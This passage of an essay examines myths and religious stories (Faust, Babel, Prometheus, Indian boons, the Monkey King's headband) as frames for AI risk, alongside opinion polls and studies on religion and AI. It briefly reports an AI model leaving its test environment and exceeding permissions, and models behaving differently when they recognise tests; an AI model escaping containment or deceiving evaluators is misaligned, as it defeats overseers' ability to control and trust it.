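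In *The Faustian Bargain*, the economist Allen Kneese (1973) used Weinberg's phrase to argue against the deal. He wrote that even a few decades of nuclear power would leave waste that people had to keep isolated for 200,000 years, and little more than a hundredth of that time has passed since the Greeks built the Parthenon. He thought Weinberg's comparison with the dikes was a poor one, partly because he believed that a breach in the 1950s had cost no lives. In fact, the 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, so the dikes are a less reassuring example of vigilance than Weinberg supposed.

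Kneese objected mainly to who would be making the bargain. He had spent his career on cost-benefit analysis, but he denied that it could justify imposing a danger on people many generations away. He argued that physicists and economists had no right to make that choice, so Congress should make it openly after a national debate. Resources for the Future's *Paying Tomorrow for Energy Today* describes the unfairness of the present generation getting the electricity while later ones are left with the perpetual care.

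Other critics thought the phrase unfair to the technology. According to American Scientist (2000), the physicist I. I. Rabi used to say that anyone who called the making of the atomic bomb a Faustian bargain had never read *Faust*. The reviewer who recalled this took Rabi to mean that the bomb's makers were trying to stop a murderous dictatorship, not selling their souls. Nuclear Green (2010), a pro-nuclear blog, argued that safer reactors, including a type developed at Weinberg's own laboratory, could end the bargain. It also argued that refusing nuclear power does harm too if people burn coal instead, a point Weinberg himself had made in 1976.

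The second reply is stronger. Faust could have turned the devil down and gone back to his books, but a country that turns down reactors still needs electricity, and coal has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. Still, Weinberg was right to worry about institutions. The Soviet Union broke up five years after the Chernobyl disaster, leaving Ukraine to look after the ruined reactor, and in 2022 Russian troops occupied the site for five weeks while the staff kept working under guard.

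### What people say AI costs

Writers who describe AI as a bargain disagree about what people are selling. In the Huxiu essay, people now give up their souls a little at a time, handing over their attention, privacy, choices and finally their thinking, because thinking is tiring. Graeff (2026), in *The AI Bargain*, expects AI to take a much larger part in people's decisions, even though most people aren't asking for it, because it will be "just good enough that we won't give it up". The Universal Set's *Artificial Intelligence is Bad for Humanity*, subtitled "Our Faustian Bargain", objects to AI partly because it does its tasks well, since otherwise it would be just another failed tool.

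Long before chatbots, the media critic Neil Postman described technology in general as a bargain with the devil. You On AI's *The Faustian Bargain* explains his view that a new technology brings benefits immediately but losses only gradually, so people accept the technology before they can see what they will lose.

Some evidence suggests that skills do fade when people rely on AI. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22 per cent of those they examined without it afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the drop.

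In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a bargain over jobs, although he did not mention Faust. He told the news site Axios that AI might cure cancer and make the economy grow by 10 per cent a year while leaving a fifth of people out of work. Amodei (2026) turned to control in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. This is close to Weinberg's condition. Unlike Weinberg, however, Amodei does not say in that sentence who is making the offer, although his own company is among those handing over the power.

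Otchere (2026), in *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI*, blames a few members of the technology elite for gambling with everyone's future without asking. Battelle Media's *Tech And Society's Faustian Bargain* (2025) uses the same phrase, "Faustian bargain", to introduce an argument that the technology industry has captured finance. The phrase can evidently cover almost any complaint about AI, so it is useful to ask in each case who loses something and whether anyone wants what they lose.

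| What people give up | Who pays | Does anyone on the other side want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and attention | Mostly the users | Yes, since companies can sell advertising and improve their models with them |
| Skills | Users, and anyone who relies on them | Not usually, though a seller may profit from customers who can't manage alone |
| Jobs | Workers | Employers want lower costs, but not unemployment as such |
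| Control over AI systems | Everybody, including people who never use AI | No, unless somebody hopes to take that control for themselves |

Only the first row is much like the legend. A better match is the 2024 deal that let OpenAI use articles from *The Atlantic*. Damon Beres, one of the magazine's own editors, called it a devil's bargain. The magazine benefited at once but risked losing readers later, and OpenAI actually wanted the articles. But the journalists who wrote them did not sign the deal.

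### Philemon and Baucis

According to Touran, Weinberg pointed out near the end of his autobiography that heaven saves Goethe's Faust. That might comfort anyone who has made a Faustian bargain, but Faust's neighbours fare much worse than he does.

In the second part of Goethe's play, Faust rules the land he has won from the sea. An old couple, Philemon and Baucis, live in a cottage on the dunes, and Faust wants their lime trees for a lookout. He has picked out another farm for them and tells Mephistopheles to move them there. Mephistopheles and his thugs break down the door, and the couple die of fright. The thugs kill a guest who resists, and the cottage burns. Faust protests that he wanted an exchange, not a robbery, and the angels still save him in the end.

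People who warn about AI seldom mention Philemon and Baucis, although their story fits the subject better than the famous signature in blood, because they never made a deal. Similarly, the patients whose growths the Polish doctors missed did not choose the software, and the Minnesota truck driver who expects to lose his job to self-driving trucks has no say in whether a haulage firm buys them. Postman said in a 1998 talk that the advantages and disadvantages of a new technology never fall evenly across a population. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that the public, which funds and fuels AI, should demand more in return than promises of economic growth.

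Even people who choose to adopt AI can't know all the terms, whereas Faust's contract specifies twenty-four years of service in exchange for his soul. A hospital that buys an AI system knows the licence fee, but not how much skill its doctors will have lost in ten years. Calling the purchase a bargain with the devil makes the buyers sound greedier than they are, since most of them are guessing at the consequences. It also makes the danger sound more certain than anyone can show.

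What can be done about a loss in a bargain depends partly on whether the other side wants what is lost. A devil who wants souls will not accept a lesser substitute. A company that makes its money from users' personal data will resist a rule against collecting it, so the public may need a law. Nobody wanted nuclear waste, and a reactor that produced less of it would have suited both its operators and the public. The skills that doctors could lose by relying on AI are probably more like the waste than the data. A hospital can have its doctors do some examinations without the software, and the software's maker loses little if they stay good at their jobs. Someone who assumes that every bargain involves a devil may look for someone to blame and overlook a fix that no one opposes.

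### Safety against speed

Pollsters have asked the public about one version of the bargain, a choice between safety rules and faster AI. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 Gallup survey that included such a question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that campaigns for regulation. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project, a political group, asked its question again after people had considered the threat of China leading the world in AI.

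| Poll | First option | Second option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | A ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
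| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban | No regulation | 63% to 17% |
| America's New Majority Project | Limits on AI development, after considering China | Develop AI as fast as possible, after considering China | 50% to 33% |

The 80 per cent in the Gallup survey includes 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans, but the question made caution easy to choose. Most people can't picture what they would lose by going "more slowly", and they might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a medicine that would arrive five years later. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people had in mind. The AI Policy Institute's wording helped its favoured option in another way, by describing the standards as measures to stop AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control, outcomes that few people want.

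Mentioning a drawback does change some answers. In the America's New Majority Project poll, support for the fastest possible development rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent, once people had thought about China, but limits were still more popular. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports the same preference among 2,702 registered voters in April, most of whom chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Yet 79 per cent of people in the Gallup survey called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes a poll about a more ordinary risk, in which only 23 per cent favoured rapid progress if it might lead to errors.

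Most people in these polls want to change the terms of the devil's offer rather than accept or refuse it as it stands. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a local data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57 per cent wanted to ban it. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent preferred to let it go ahead. A contract that is ready for signature can only be accepted or refused, but a town council or a parliament can change the terms and revise them again later.

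The idea of a Faustian bargain is most useful before people have grown used to the benefit. An AI system's help is obvious on the first day, but the loss of a skill may take years to show, and someone with Faust in mind will at least ask about that loss. When Weinberg called nuclear power a Faustian bargain, he annoyed his colleagues but made it hard to avoid the question of who would guard the waste.

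The story of a bargain with the devil can mislead people about what happens after the bargain is made, because it shows one man bound by an irrevocable contract, whereas millions of people go on making choices about a technology. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, which ended the supply of electricity from them and stopped the waste from piling up, but Germans still have to look after the existing waste. AI will probably also have some effects that can be reversed and some that can't. A hospital that regrets relying on its software can train its doctors to work without it, at some expense, but the release of an open-weight model is permanent. Before making a bargain of this kind, people should find out which of its drawbacks would remain if they later changed their minds.

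## Overreaching: Babel, Prometheus and religious warnings

Overreaching means making or taking something that humans have no right to make or take, whatever the consequences. Some critics think that building certain kinds of AI would be wrong in this way, even if it harmed no one. Their objection differs from the warning in the Faust story, where the bargain is bad because of what Faust has to give up. One way to tell whether people object to overreaching itself is to ask if they would still oppose an AI system that worked perfectly, benefited everyone and could be switched off at any time. Those who would not oppose it were worried about something else, such as control or jobs.

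### Eden, Babel and the theft of fire

In the garden of Eden, God forbids Adam to eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. Adam and Eve eat from it anyway, and God expels them before they can also eat from the tree of life and live forever. A few chapters later in Genesis, in the story of Babel, all people share one language. They bake bricks and start building a city and a tower with its top in the heavens, hoping to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God confuses their language and scatters them.

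Cathleen Chopra-McGowan, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible writing in the Catholic magazine America, sees the same pattern in the stories of Eden and Babel. God keeps immortality from human beings in Eden, and at Babel he takes away the power that a common language gives them. She points out that the builders are right about their strength, since God himself says that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them.

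The Greek story differs in who deserves the blame. Zeus has hidden fire from humans, and Prometheus steals it back for them. Zeus chains him to a rock, where an eagle eats his liver, but people keep the fire and nobody suggests they should return it. In *Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy traditionally credited to Aeschylus, Zeus is a tyrant who has just come to power, and Prometheus says he also taught humans writing, arithmetic and medicine. An audience that sides with Prometheus could see an AI developer as a benefactor whom jealous authorities want to stop.

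| Story | Did anyone announce the limit? | What do people keep? | What do they lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eden | Yes, God forbids the fruit | Knowledge of good and evil | The garden and the chance to live for ever |
| Babel | No, God never forbids the tower | Their lives and their skills | Their common language and the unfinished city |
| Prometheus | Not as a rule, but Zeus has hidden the fire | Fire | A life without toil and sickness, which Zeus ends by sending Pandora |

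In none of these stories does the thing itself get out of control. The tower in Genesis does not even fall on anyone.

Plato tells a different version in his dialogue *Protagoras*. Prometheus gives people fire and technical skill but cannot reach the art of living together, which Zeus keeps in his own house. Whenever people gather in cities they wrong one another, until Zeus sends Hermes to give all of them a sense of justice and shame. In this version people suffer because they have technology without politics, and Zeus helps them by supplying the politics rather than taking back the fire.

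### Leo XIV's two building sites

The most prominent use of Babel in the debate about AI comes from Pope Leo XIV. On 25 May 2026 he presented his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), the 82-page *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). Polonetsky and Tene note in *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (2026) that he chose his name to recall Leo XIII, the pope who responded to the industrial age.

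Leo begins with "a pivotal choice" between a new Tower of Babel and "the city in which God and humanity dwell together". His model for building the city is Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem in the fifth century BC. Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above", Leo writes, but called the families together, gave each a section of the wall and listened to their concerns. The walls stand for ethical limits on the power of technology. Leo's alternative to the tower is also a building project, so he can't be objecting to building itself.

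He objects mostly to Babel's uniformity. He condemns "the pretense that a single language—even a digital one—can translate everything", including what is mysterious about a person, into data and performance. His complaint is about reducing people to what a system can measure and has little to do with forbidden knowledge.

Leo's requests to governments and companies fit this reading. According to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, he acknowledges AI's benefits but wants ethical oversight, and warns that AI could otherwise deepen inequality and concentrate power. The encyclical also deals with autonomous weapons, labour and the mining of minerals for data centres. Leo did not offer technical answers. He said he had deliberately chosen a strong word in saying AI should be "disarmed", because the moment needed words that would awaken consciences.

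Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation. In the encyclical's terms, he could be one of the tower's architects. Olah said that ambition, competition and money influence developers, and that they need "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Moral critics can tell a company that it is failing, but unlike regulators, they can't make it stop.

Leo also quotes Gandalf, the wizard who refuses Tolkien's ring. *Why Pope Leo Quoted Tolkien's Gandalf* (Pearce, 2026) draws from both Leo and Tolkien the lesson that AI should be judged by its service to the human person, not by its power. Gandalf suits an encyclical about concentrated power better than Prometheus would, because he turns down power that he would have used for good.

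Supporters and critics of Leo's use of Babel agree that it is about uniformity. Polonetsky and Tene, who write about privacy law, approve of it, and contrast one tower under one name with a wall of many gates, where each family is responsible for its own part. In *Leo XIV’s AI Encyclical Turns Synodality Into a New Tower of Babel*, the traditionalist Catholic newspaper The Remnant objects that Leo has turned the story into a defence of pluralism and diversity.

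Chopra-McGowan thinks Leo could have gone further. In her view, he still presents Babel partly as a story about people who forget where their power comes from, while the text is about people who really are powerful. A world with one language is easier to govern, monitor and manipulate, and she considers this the more relevant warning for AI.

She also finds Nehemiah an awkward hero. In the Bible he manages an empire's resources, organises labour and enforces compliance. He boasts of how he treated Judeans who had married outsiders: "I beat some of them and pulled out their hair." Walls also keep people out as well as protecting those inside. This doesn't refute Leo, who was writing something closer to a sermon than to biblical scholarship, but his example of shared power includes much of the central control he warns against. The case for sharing power over AI therefore needs support other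 than Nehemiah's record.

### What the rabbis added

Jewish commentators have found other faults in the builders. In a rabbinic retelling that Polonetsky and Tene describe, the tower is so tall that carrying a brick to the top takes a year. The builders weep when a brick falls but keep working when a worker falls to his death. Polonetsky and Tene apply this to companies that treat the people they replace with AI as budget items, and to weapons that choose their own targets.

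In another rabbinic story, a builder whose language God has just confused asks for an axe. His partner hands him a shovel, and he attacks the partner in a rage. Polonetsky and Tene connect this to a future in which AI systems design markets and institutions that work efficiently but that nobody can understand, so people could not correct them or meaningfully consent to them. This worry about oversight would apply even if every system did what its owners wanted. The story matches it only loosely, because God confuses the builders to stop their project, whereas a market that nobody understands might keep running profitably.

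None of these serious concerns is strictly about overreaching. The builders could have mourned the worker, and engineers can try to make their systems easier to understand. A company that did both would have addressed the rabbis' concerns without giving up its ambitious project.

### Demons, the Antichrist and idols

At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, Elon Musk suggested regulating AI, perhaps nationally and internationally, and then said that "we are summoning the demon". He compared AI's developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. Musk was using religious language to express a worry about control, since the man's mistake is to believe that the holy water will work.

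Like Musk, Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel has money in the industry, but he used religious language to warn about people who want to restrain technology rather than about the technology itself. In four lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he spoke about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before its end. Thiel argued that such a figure would come to power today by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering a world government to prevent it. According to press reports, he gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples.

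Thiel and Leo favor different policies, but both fear a single power over everyone. Leo sees it forming in a few technology companies, and Thiel in a government strong enough to restrain such companies. Polonetsky and Tene worry about both. They want law to have final authority over AI, but they distrust the idea of one worldwide set of rules. They cite an ancient Jewish rule that a defendant in a capital case was acquitted if every judge voted to convict, because a court without dissent had presumably stopped thinking.

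Someone who fears a single power ruling everyone still has to find out which power is closest to doing so, and whether separate national rules could deal with a danger that crosses borders. If one country allowed companies to publish a model that helps criminals break into computers, people everywhere would be at risk, however strict their own laws.

Other religious writers worry that people will worship AI. The main concern in religionprof (2026), *Religion And Rogue AI*, is that people will treat "the work of their hands as divine", not that AI will become sentient and rebel. Polonetsky and Tene report a similar point from the writer Yuval Levin, who cited Psalm 115. The psalm mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak and eyes but cannot see, and warns that those who make and trust them become like them.

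The psalm's warning about worshippers fits AI, but its description of idols as powerless does not. A chatbot can speak, and an agent can book flights and break into computers, so nobody should infer from the psalm that AI is harmless. Someone who gets used to treating judgement as computation might still become a poorer judge, whether or not the machine is any good. This danger also needs different remedies from Musk's demon, because an off switch doesn't help people who admire a machine too much to turn it off.

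### The argument written out

The overreaching argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. There are things that human beings may not make, even if they could make them safely.
2. Advanced AI is one of them.
3. So building it is wrong, whatever happens afterwards.

The first difficulty is saying where the limit lies. The Eden story contains an explicit command, but no scripture mentions computers. Many people would draw the line at interfering with nature, but that would also rule out vaccines. Others would draw it at making a mind, which they regard as God's work. Alan Turing answered this objection in 1950, arguing that building thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does. Religious tradition is also divided on this point. In the Talmud, Rava creates a man and his colleague turns the man back to dust, but nobody accuses Rava of a sin.

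The limit also seems to move. When the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, critics said doctors were playing God. More than ten million children have since been conceived this way, and the objection has largely faded outside the churches that still oppose the procedure. A believer can fairly answer that a shift in public opinion doesn't change what is right. But anyone who treats the feeling of a limit as evidence that one exists should explain why that feeling has so often disappeared once people got used to a technology.

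The harms of AI can be listed separately: lost jobs, concentrated power, weapons, systems that nobody can stop and institutions that nobody understands. Each has its own evidence and remedies. Does the charge of overreaching add anything to the list?

For a believer, making an artificial mind can be wrong even if it harms no one else. If it means claiming God's place, the wrong is against God, and neither a safety test nor a vote could answer that objection. Pope Leo's objection is less absolute. Catholic News Service reported that, at the presentation of the encyclical, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández stressed that human beings have infinite dignity and that AI cannot replicate their capacity to suffer, grow and love. On that view, the wrong is treating a machine as a person or a person as a machine, which people can avoid while still building AI.

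In 2004, the philosopher Michael Sandel made a version of this warning that does not depend on God. Writing about the genetic enhancement of children, he objected to "a Promethean aspiration to remake nature" to serve our purposes. He thought that people who try to master everything lose the humility that comes from accepting what they did not choose. His argument is weaker for AI, because a data centre does not replace anything that people received as a gift. It applies better to plans to use AI to redesign human beings.

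A simpler, secular version of the objection seems stronger. A man who drives drunk through a village and hits nobody has still done wrong, because he had no right to gamble with the villagers' lives. Some developers have said they believe their work might kill everyone, and they are open to the same charge even if all goes well. The charge no longer holds if the risk becomes very small, or if the people who bear it agree to it through institutions they can trust. So for someone without religious belief, the remaining objection is about permission, meaning who decides to take the risk and on whose behalf.

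It is hard to know how many people hold the stricter view. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 21 per cent of respondents preferred a ban on more powerful AI systems to mandatory safety standards, but the pollsters didn't ask whether those respondents would still want the ban if the systems were safe.

### Are religious people warier of AI?

If religious belief makes people see AI as overreaching, believers should on average oppose it more than others do. Some studies find this. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious people in the United States, the more religious were more inclined to see AI as a threat.

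The American survey also covered three possible reasons for the link: how progressive people's moral views were, whether they believed that God created human beings in his image, and how much they disliked the idea of "playing God". The researchers suggest that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature help to explain it. This survey comes closest to measuring the overreaching intuition, but it shows only that certain attitudes go together, not that one causes another. Because everyone in the sample was religious, it also can't show how believers differ from atheists.

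However, *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, a study of Polish and British students, cites evidence that people who practise their religion more often are more willing to trust AI. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate feelings about AI, slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most varied and intense feelings.

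Experiments might have settled which way the influence runs. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight experiments with a total of 2,462 participants. Those led to think about God were more willing than others to accept recommendations from AI. The researchers proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible, so a human adviser seems less superior to a machine. The paper also included data on the use of automated financial advisers among 53,563 people in 21 countries.

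The finding did not hold up well. *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) repeated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online, following the original procedures closely. None of the five effects differed statistically from zero. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of them. Even a correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than a tenth of one per cent of the variation.

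Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say why the results had changed. The original researchers' response, Karataş and Cutright (2024), *Reply to Moore et al*, considers whether participants had followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Either could matter, but the researchers proposed these explanations after the failed repeat, so a new experiment needs to test them. Until then, nobody should assume that religious thoughts make people trust AI. Companies also shouldn't act on Cutright's suggestion that subtle reminders of human smallness could make customers more open to AI's advice, because this probably wouldn't work and would be a poor way to treat customers even if it did.

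AI may also influence religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* includes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three recent advances, either in AI or in other sciences. Those who read about AI expressed less religious conviction afterwards. The researchers suspected that people see AI, like God, as less bound by the laws of nature than chemistry or medicine. If AI does compete with religion in this way, believers have a reason to be wary of it that is unrelated to the Babel story.

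These studies probably disagree partly because they asked about different things. A person can object to making AI because it seems like playing God, and still use it for advice on a mutual fund. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, observe that religious chatbots are popular even though people are uneasy about machines making moral decisions, and argue that wariness and openness can coexist in the same religious population. People also object to some uses of AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about seven in ten US adults thought that AI should have no role in advising people about their faith in God.

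### "AI doom is a religion"

Some people use the comparison with religion to criticize those who fear AI. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that concern about the risks of AI had taken on all the marks of a "millenarian apocalypse cult", one that expects the world to end soon. There is a real resemblance, since people who fear an AI catastrophe describe a being of immense power, a day when everything changes, and a small group who saw it coming and ask others to make sacrifices.

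But resembling a religion doesn't make a claim false. In 2003 the novelist Michael Crichton called environmentalism a religion with its own Eden, fall and judgement day, but the planet has continued to warm. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on what the systems can do and whether people can stop them, and we can't judge either from the form of the story.

Apocalyptic predictions have a terrible record, as Andreessen's side could point out. That is a good reason to distrust people who predict the end of the world from scripture or a feeling, but a weaker reason to distrust predictions based on tests of machines. The record is also biased, because if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

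The comparison also applies to hopes for AI. Some enthusiasts expect it to end disease and scarcity, or to preserve people's minds after death. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who spoke at the encyclical's presentation, said the document challenges the idea that AI can "save" humanity. If a religious form were enough to discredit a view of AI, it would discredit these hopes as well as the fears. It would also discredit Thiel's case against restraint, which is more openly religious than anything Yudkowsky has written.

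The useful part of the objection is a question that both sides can answer: what evidence would change your mind? Someone who expects AI to escape human control, or who dismisses the danger, should be able to name test results that would make them less confident. The OpenAI model that left its test environment in July 2026 is evidence that agents will exceed their permissions, but it is far from showing that they will destroy humanity.

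## Whether cultures with other stories see AI differently

Most of the stories discussed so far are European, or reached the debate about AI through European retellings. If such stories taught people to fear losing control of AI, people who grew up with other stories should fear it less. The entrepreneur Joi Ito made a similar argument in a 2018 essay for *Wired*, "Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not". He wrote that followers of Shinto find spirits in objects as well as in people and, unlike Jews, Christians and the ancient Greeks, don't think human beings are particularly special.

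Wilde (2025), in *Fear of artificial intelligence or fear of looking in the mirror?*, calls the fear the "Western machine-takeover imaginary", where an imaginary is a picture of the world that a society shares. An article in Asia Times also treats the fear as Western but attributes much of it to science fiction from the 1980s, which would make it about forty years old rather than three thousand. The University of Melbourne's *‘Artificial intelligence’ myths have existed for centuries* uses the Prometheus myth to explain the opposite attitude, investors' eagerness to fund AI companies. A myth that can account for both fear and enthusiasm doesn't explain much unless we know when it leads to each.

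Anyone who blames Western myth for the fear has to believe four things:

1. Western tales punish people who make artificial servants or take powers that are not theirs.
2. Other traditions don't tell such tales.
3. People in the West are more afraid of losing control of AI than people elsewhere.
4. The tales are the reason.

### Makers who get away with it

In Western tales, some makers are punished and others are rewarded. Zeus chains Prometheus to a rock, but in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with his ivory statue and marries her after Venus brings her to life, and they have a child. In the Talmud, Rava creates a man and is not punished, and in the folktale "The Smith and the Devil" the smith keeps his soul.

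It is also hard to say which tales are Western. Midas ruled Phrygia, in what is now Turkey. The genie comes from Arabic folklore, both Jews and Christians shaped the golem legend, and people from Scandinavia to India tell the tale of the smith.

In the *Liezi*, a Chinese Daoist book, the craftsman Yan Shi shows King Mu an artificial man that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines at the end of the performance, the king is about to have Yan Shi executed. Yan Shi hurriedly takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The king examines the pieces and is delighted. His fear ends when he can see how the figure works, but no one can yet give a nervous user of a language model that kind of explanation.

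Chinese thinkers also worried about what machines do to the people who use them. In the *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist classic, an old gardener carries water to his plot in a jug. A passer-by tells him about a device that would do a day's watering with little effort. The gardener says he knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because people with machines end up with machine-like hearts. An extract in Big Think (2025) from the book *Machine Decision Is Not Final* cites the *Zhuangzi*'s warning against "clever machines" as evidence that some worries about technology are universal.

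### A boon that nobody can take back

In an Indian tale, the demon Bhasmasura worships the god Shiva so devotedly that Shiva offers him a boon. Bhasmasura asks for the power to burn to ashes anyone whose head he touches. Shiva grants it, and the demon tries to use it on Shiva, who runs away. The god Vishnu then appears as Mohini, a beautiful dancer, and the infatuated demon copies her steps. When she puts a hand on her head, he does the same and burns to ashes.

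Rajnath Singh, India's defence minister, applied this tale to AI at a security conference in New Delhi on 30 April 2026. Republic World's *AI Like Bhasmasur, Can't Just See Rosy Picture* quotes him describing a model that can find and exploit software flaws. He said it could protect banks, hospitals and the power grid, but could destroy them in the wrong hands. The account on Singh's website, *India is recognised globally for IT (Information Technology) & Pakistan for IT* (2026), leaves out the demon but reports his warning that AI might "spiral out of control".

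The tale fits these two dangers in different ways. If the AI model is the burning touch, the danger comes from whoever holds it, since the touch has no will of its own. If the model is the demon, its developer is Shiva, who granted the power without asking what the demon wanted it for. On either reading, the giver can't simply cancel the gift, and English speakers draw the same conclusion from the genie and the bottle.

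In the same speech, despite the tale, Singh praised the use of AI in missiles and surveillance, and in a service that helps retired soldiers with their pensions.

*Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra*, a commentary from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, compares AGI to a weapon in the *Mahabharata*. The Brahmastra is the most powerful weapon in the Indian epics, and teachers reveal its use only to warriors they consider worthy. Near the end of a ruinous war, Ashwatthama fires one in anger and Arjuna fires another in reply. Arjuna then calls his back, but Ashwatthama, like Lucian's Eucrates, has learned only how to start something, not how to stop it. His weapon strikes an unborn child, and a god has to save the child.

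The commentary warns that no god will step in if somebody like Ashwatthama gets AGI. It recommends making someone accountable for AGI before anyone finishes building it, and creating an international task force like the one that sets standards against money laundering. In its reading of the epic, such a weapon belongs with people fit to hold it, and Ashwatthama's father misjudged his son. Gandalf thought nobody was fit to hold the ring, including himself. So the two traditions can suggest different remedies, even though either could frighten a reader just as much.

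Indian myth also has wishes that fail because of their wording. The demon king Hiranyakashipu obtains a boon that neither man nor beast can kill him, by day or by night, indoors or outdoors. Vishnu comes as a creature half man and half lion and kills him at dusk, on a threshold. Another demon, Adi, asks to be safe from death unless he changes shape, then changes shape to get at Shiva, who kills him. Hiranyakashipu's boon illustrates the trouble with instructions better than Midas's wish does, because he added conditions, as people usually say Midas should have, and the boon still failed. Yudkowsky made the same point about his wishing device.

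### The headband

The sixteenth-century Chinese novel *Journey to the West* contains perhaps the most carefully designed control device in any of these stories. Sun Wukong, the Monkey King, fights the armies of heaven until the Buddha pins him under a mountain for five hundred years. He is released to protect Tripitaka, a monk travelling to India for Buddhist scriptures. Monkey could easily kill the monk, so the bodhisattva Guanyin supplies a gold headband, which Tripitaka tricks him into wearing, and a spell that makes it tighten painfully around his skull.

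The monk, Tripitaka, uses the spell to punish violence. Journey to the West Research's *Archive #29* recounts that he recites it in chapter 56 after Monkey beats a group of bandits to death. But he badly misjudges Monkey in chapter 27, when a demon approaches the travellers disguised as a young woman, then as her mother, then as her father. Monkey, who can see through disguises, strikes each time. Tripitaka sees only murdered villagers, recites the spell until Monkey is rolling on the ground, and finally sends him away. Soon afterwards another demon captures Tripitaka.

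The headband works every time, but Monkey suffers unjustly because his overseer knows less than he does. People who supervise an AI system more skilled than themselves face the same problem, which the stories of the golem and the sorcerer's apprentice don't address. The chapter might also teach the wrong lesson, because Monkey happens to be telling the truth about the demon. An overseer who learned from this to trust the more knowledgeable party would be helpless against a system that lied.

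At the end of the novel, Monkey becomes a Buddha, asks Tripitaka to take the band off, and finds that it has already vanished. In *The Monkey King*, an account in the USC Digital Folklore Archives, a storyteller remembers the Buddha removing the band and replacing it with a halo. Both endings imply that control can end once the servant has become good. With AI, someone would have to know when that had happened, which is hard to establish by testing because some models already behave differently when they recognize a test.

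Journey to the West Research's *The Origin of Sun Wukong's Golden Headband* describes the scholar Wang Tuancheng's theory that the band derives partly from the metal collars slaves wore in Han dynasty China. If Wang is right, Monkey is, like Aladdin's genie, a magical servant whom storytellers modelled on enslaved people.

Chinese speakers call any annoying restriction a "tightening spell", so anyone who wants to regulate AI could use the image. The Monkey King is a familiar character. Chen (2026) reports in *Chinese platforms remove viral AI videos pairing Monkey King and Lin Daiyu* that in October 2026 video platforms took down thousands of AI-generated clips that matched him with the heroine of another classic novel. Those clips were about romance, though, and Chinese writers who discuss the dangers of AI also use much newer or foreign material. The Huxiu essay used Faust. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*,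 Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Communist Party's Central Party School, warns of an AI "Chernobyl accident" and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and backup systems.

Others use no story. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), the engineer Wu Hequan starts from how language models work, which is by calculating probable outputs without genuine perception. A person can want control over AI for that reason without knowing the myth of Prometheus.

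### Old tools in Japan

People who argue that culture can make a society relaxed about machines usually cite Japan. They point to Shinto, robot heroes such as Astro Boy, and the belief in *tsukumogami*, household tools that gain a spirit after about a hundred years.

The best-known tale about these tools, the medieval *Tsukumogami ki* ("Record of Tool Spirits"), is violent. Households throw out old tools at the yearly cleaning, before they are old enough to come alive. The tools resent this after so many years of service. They turn themselves into demons, settle in the hills near Kyoto, and kill people and cattle for food. When a set of prayer beads argues against revenge, the others beat it. Buddhist guardians eventually defeat the tools, which repent, become monks and attain enlightenment.

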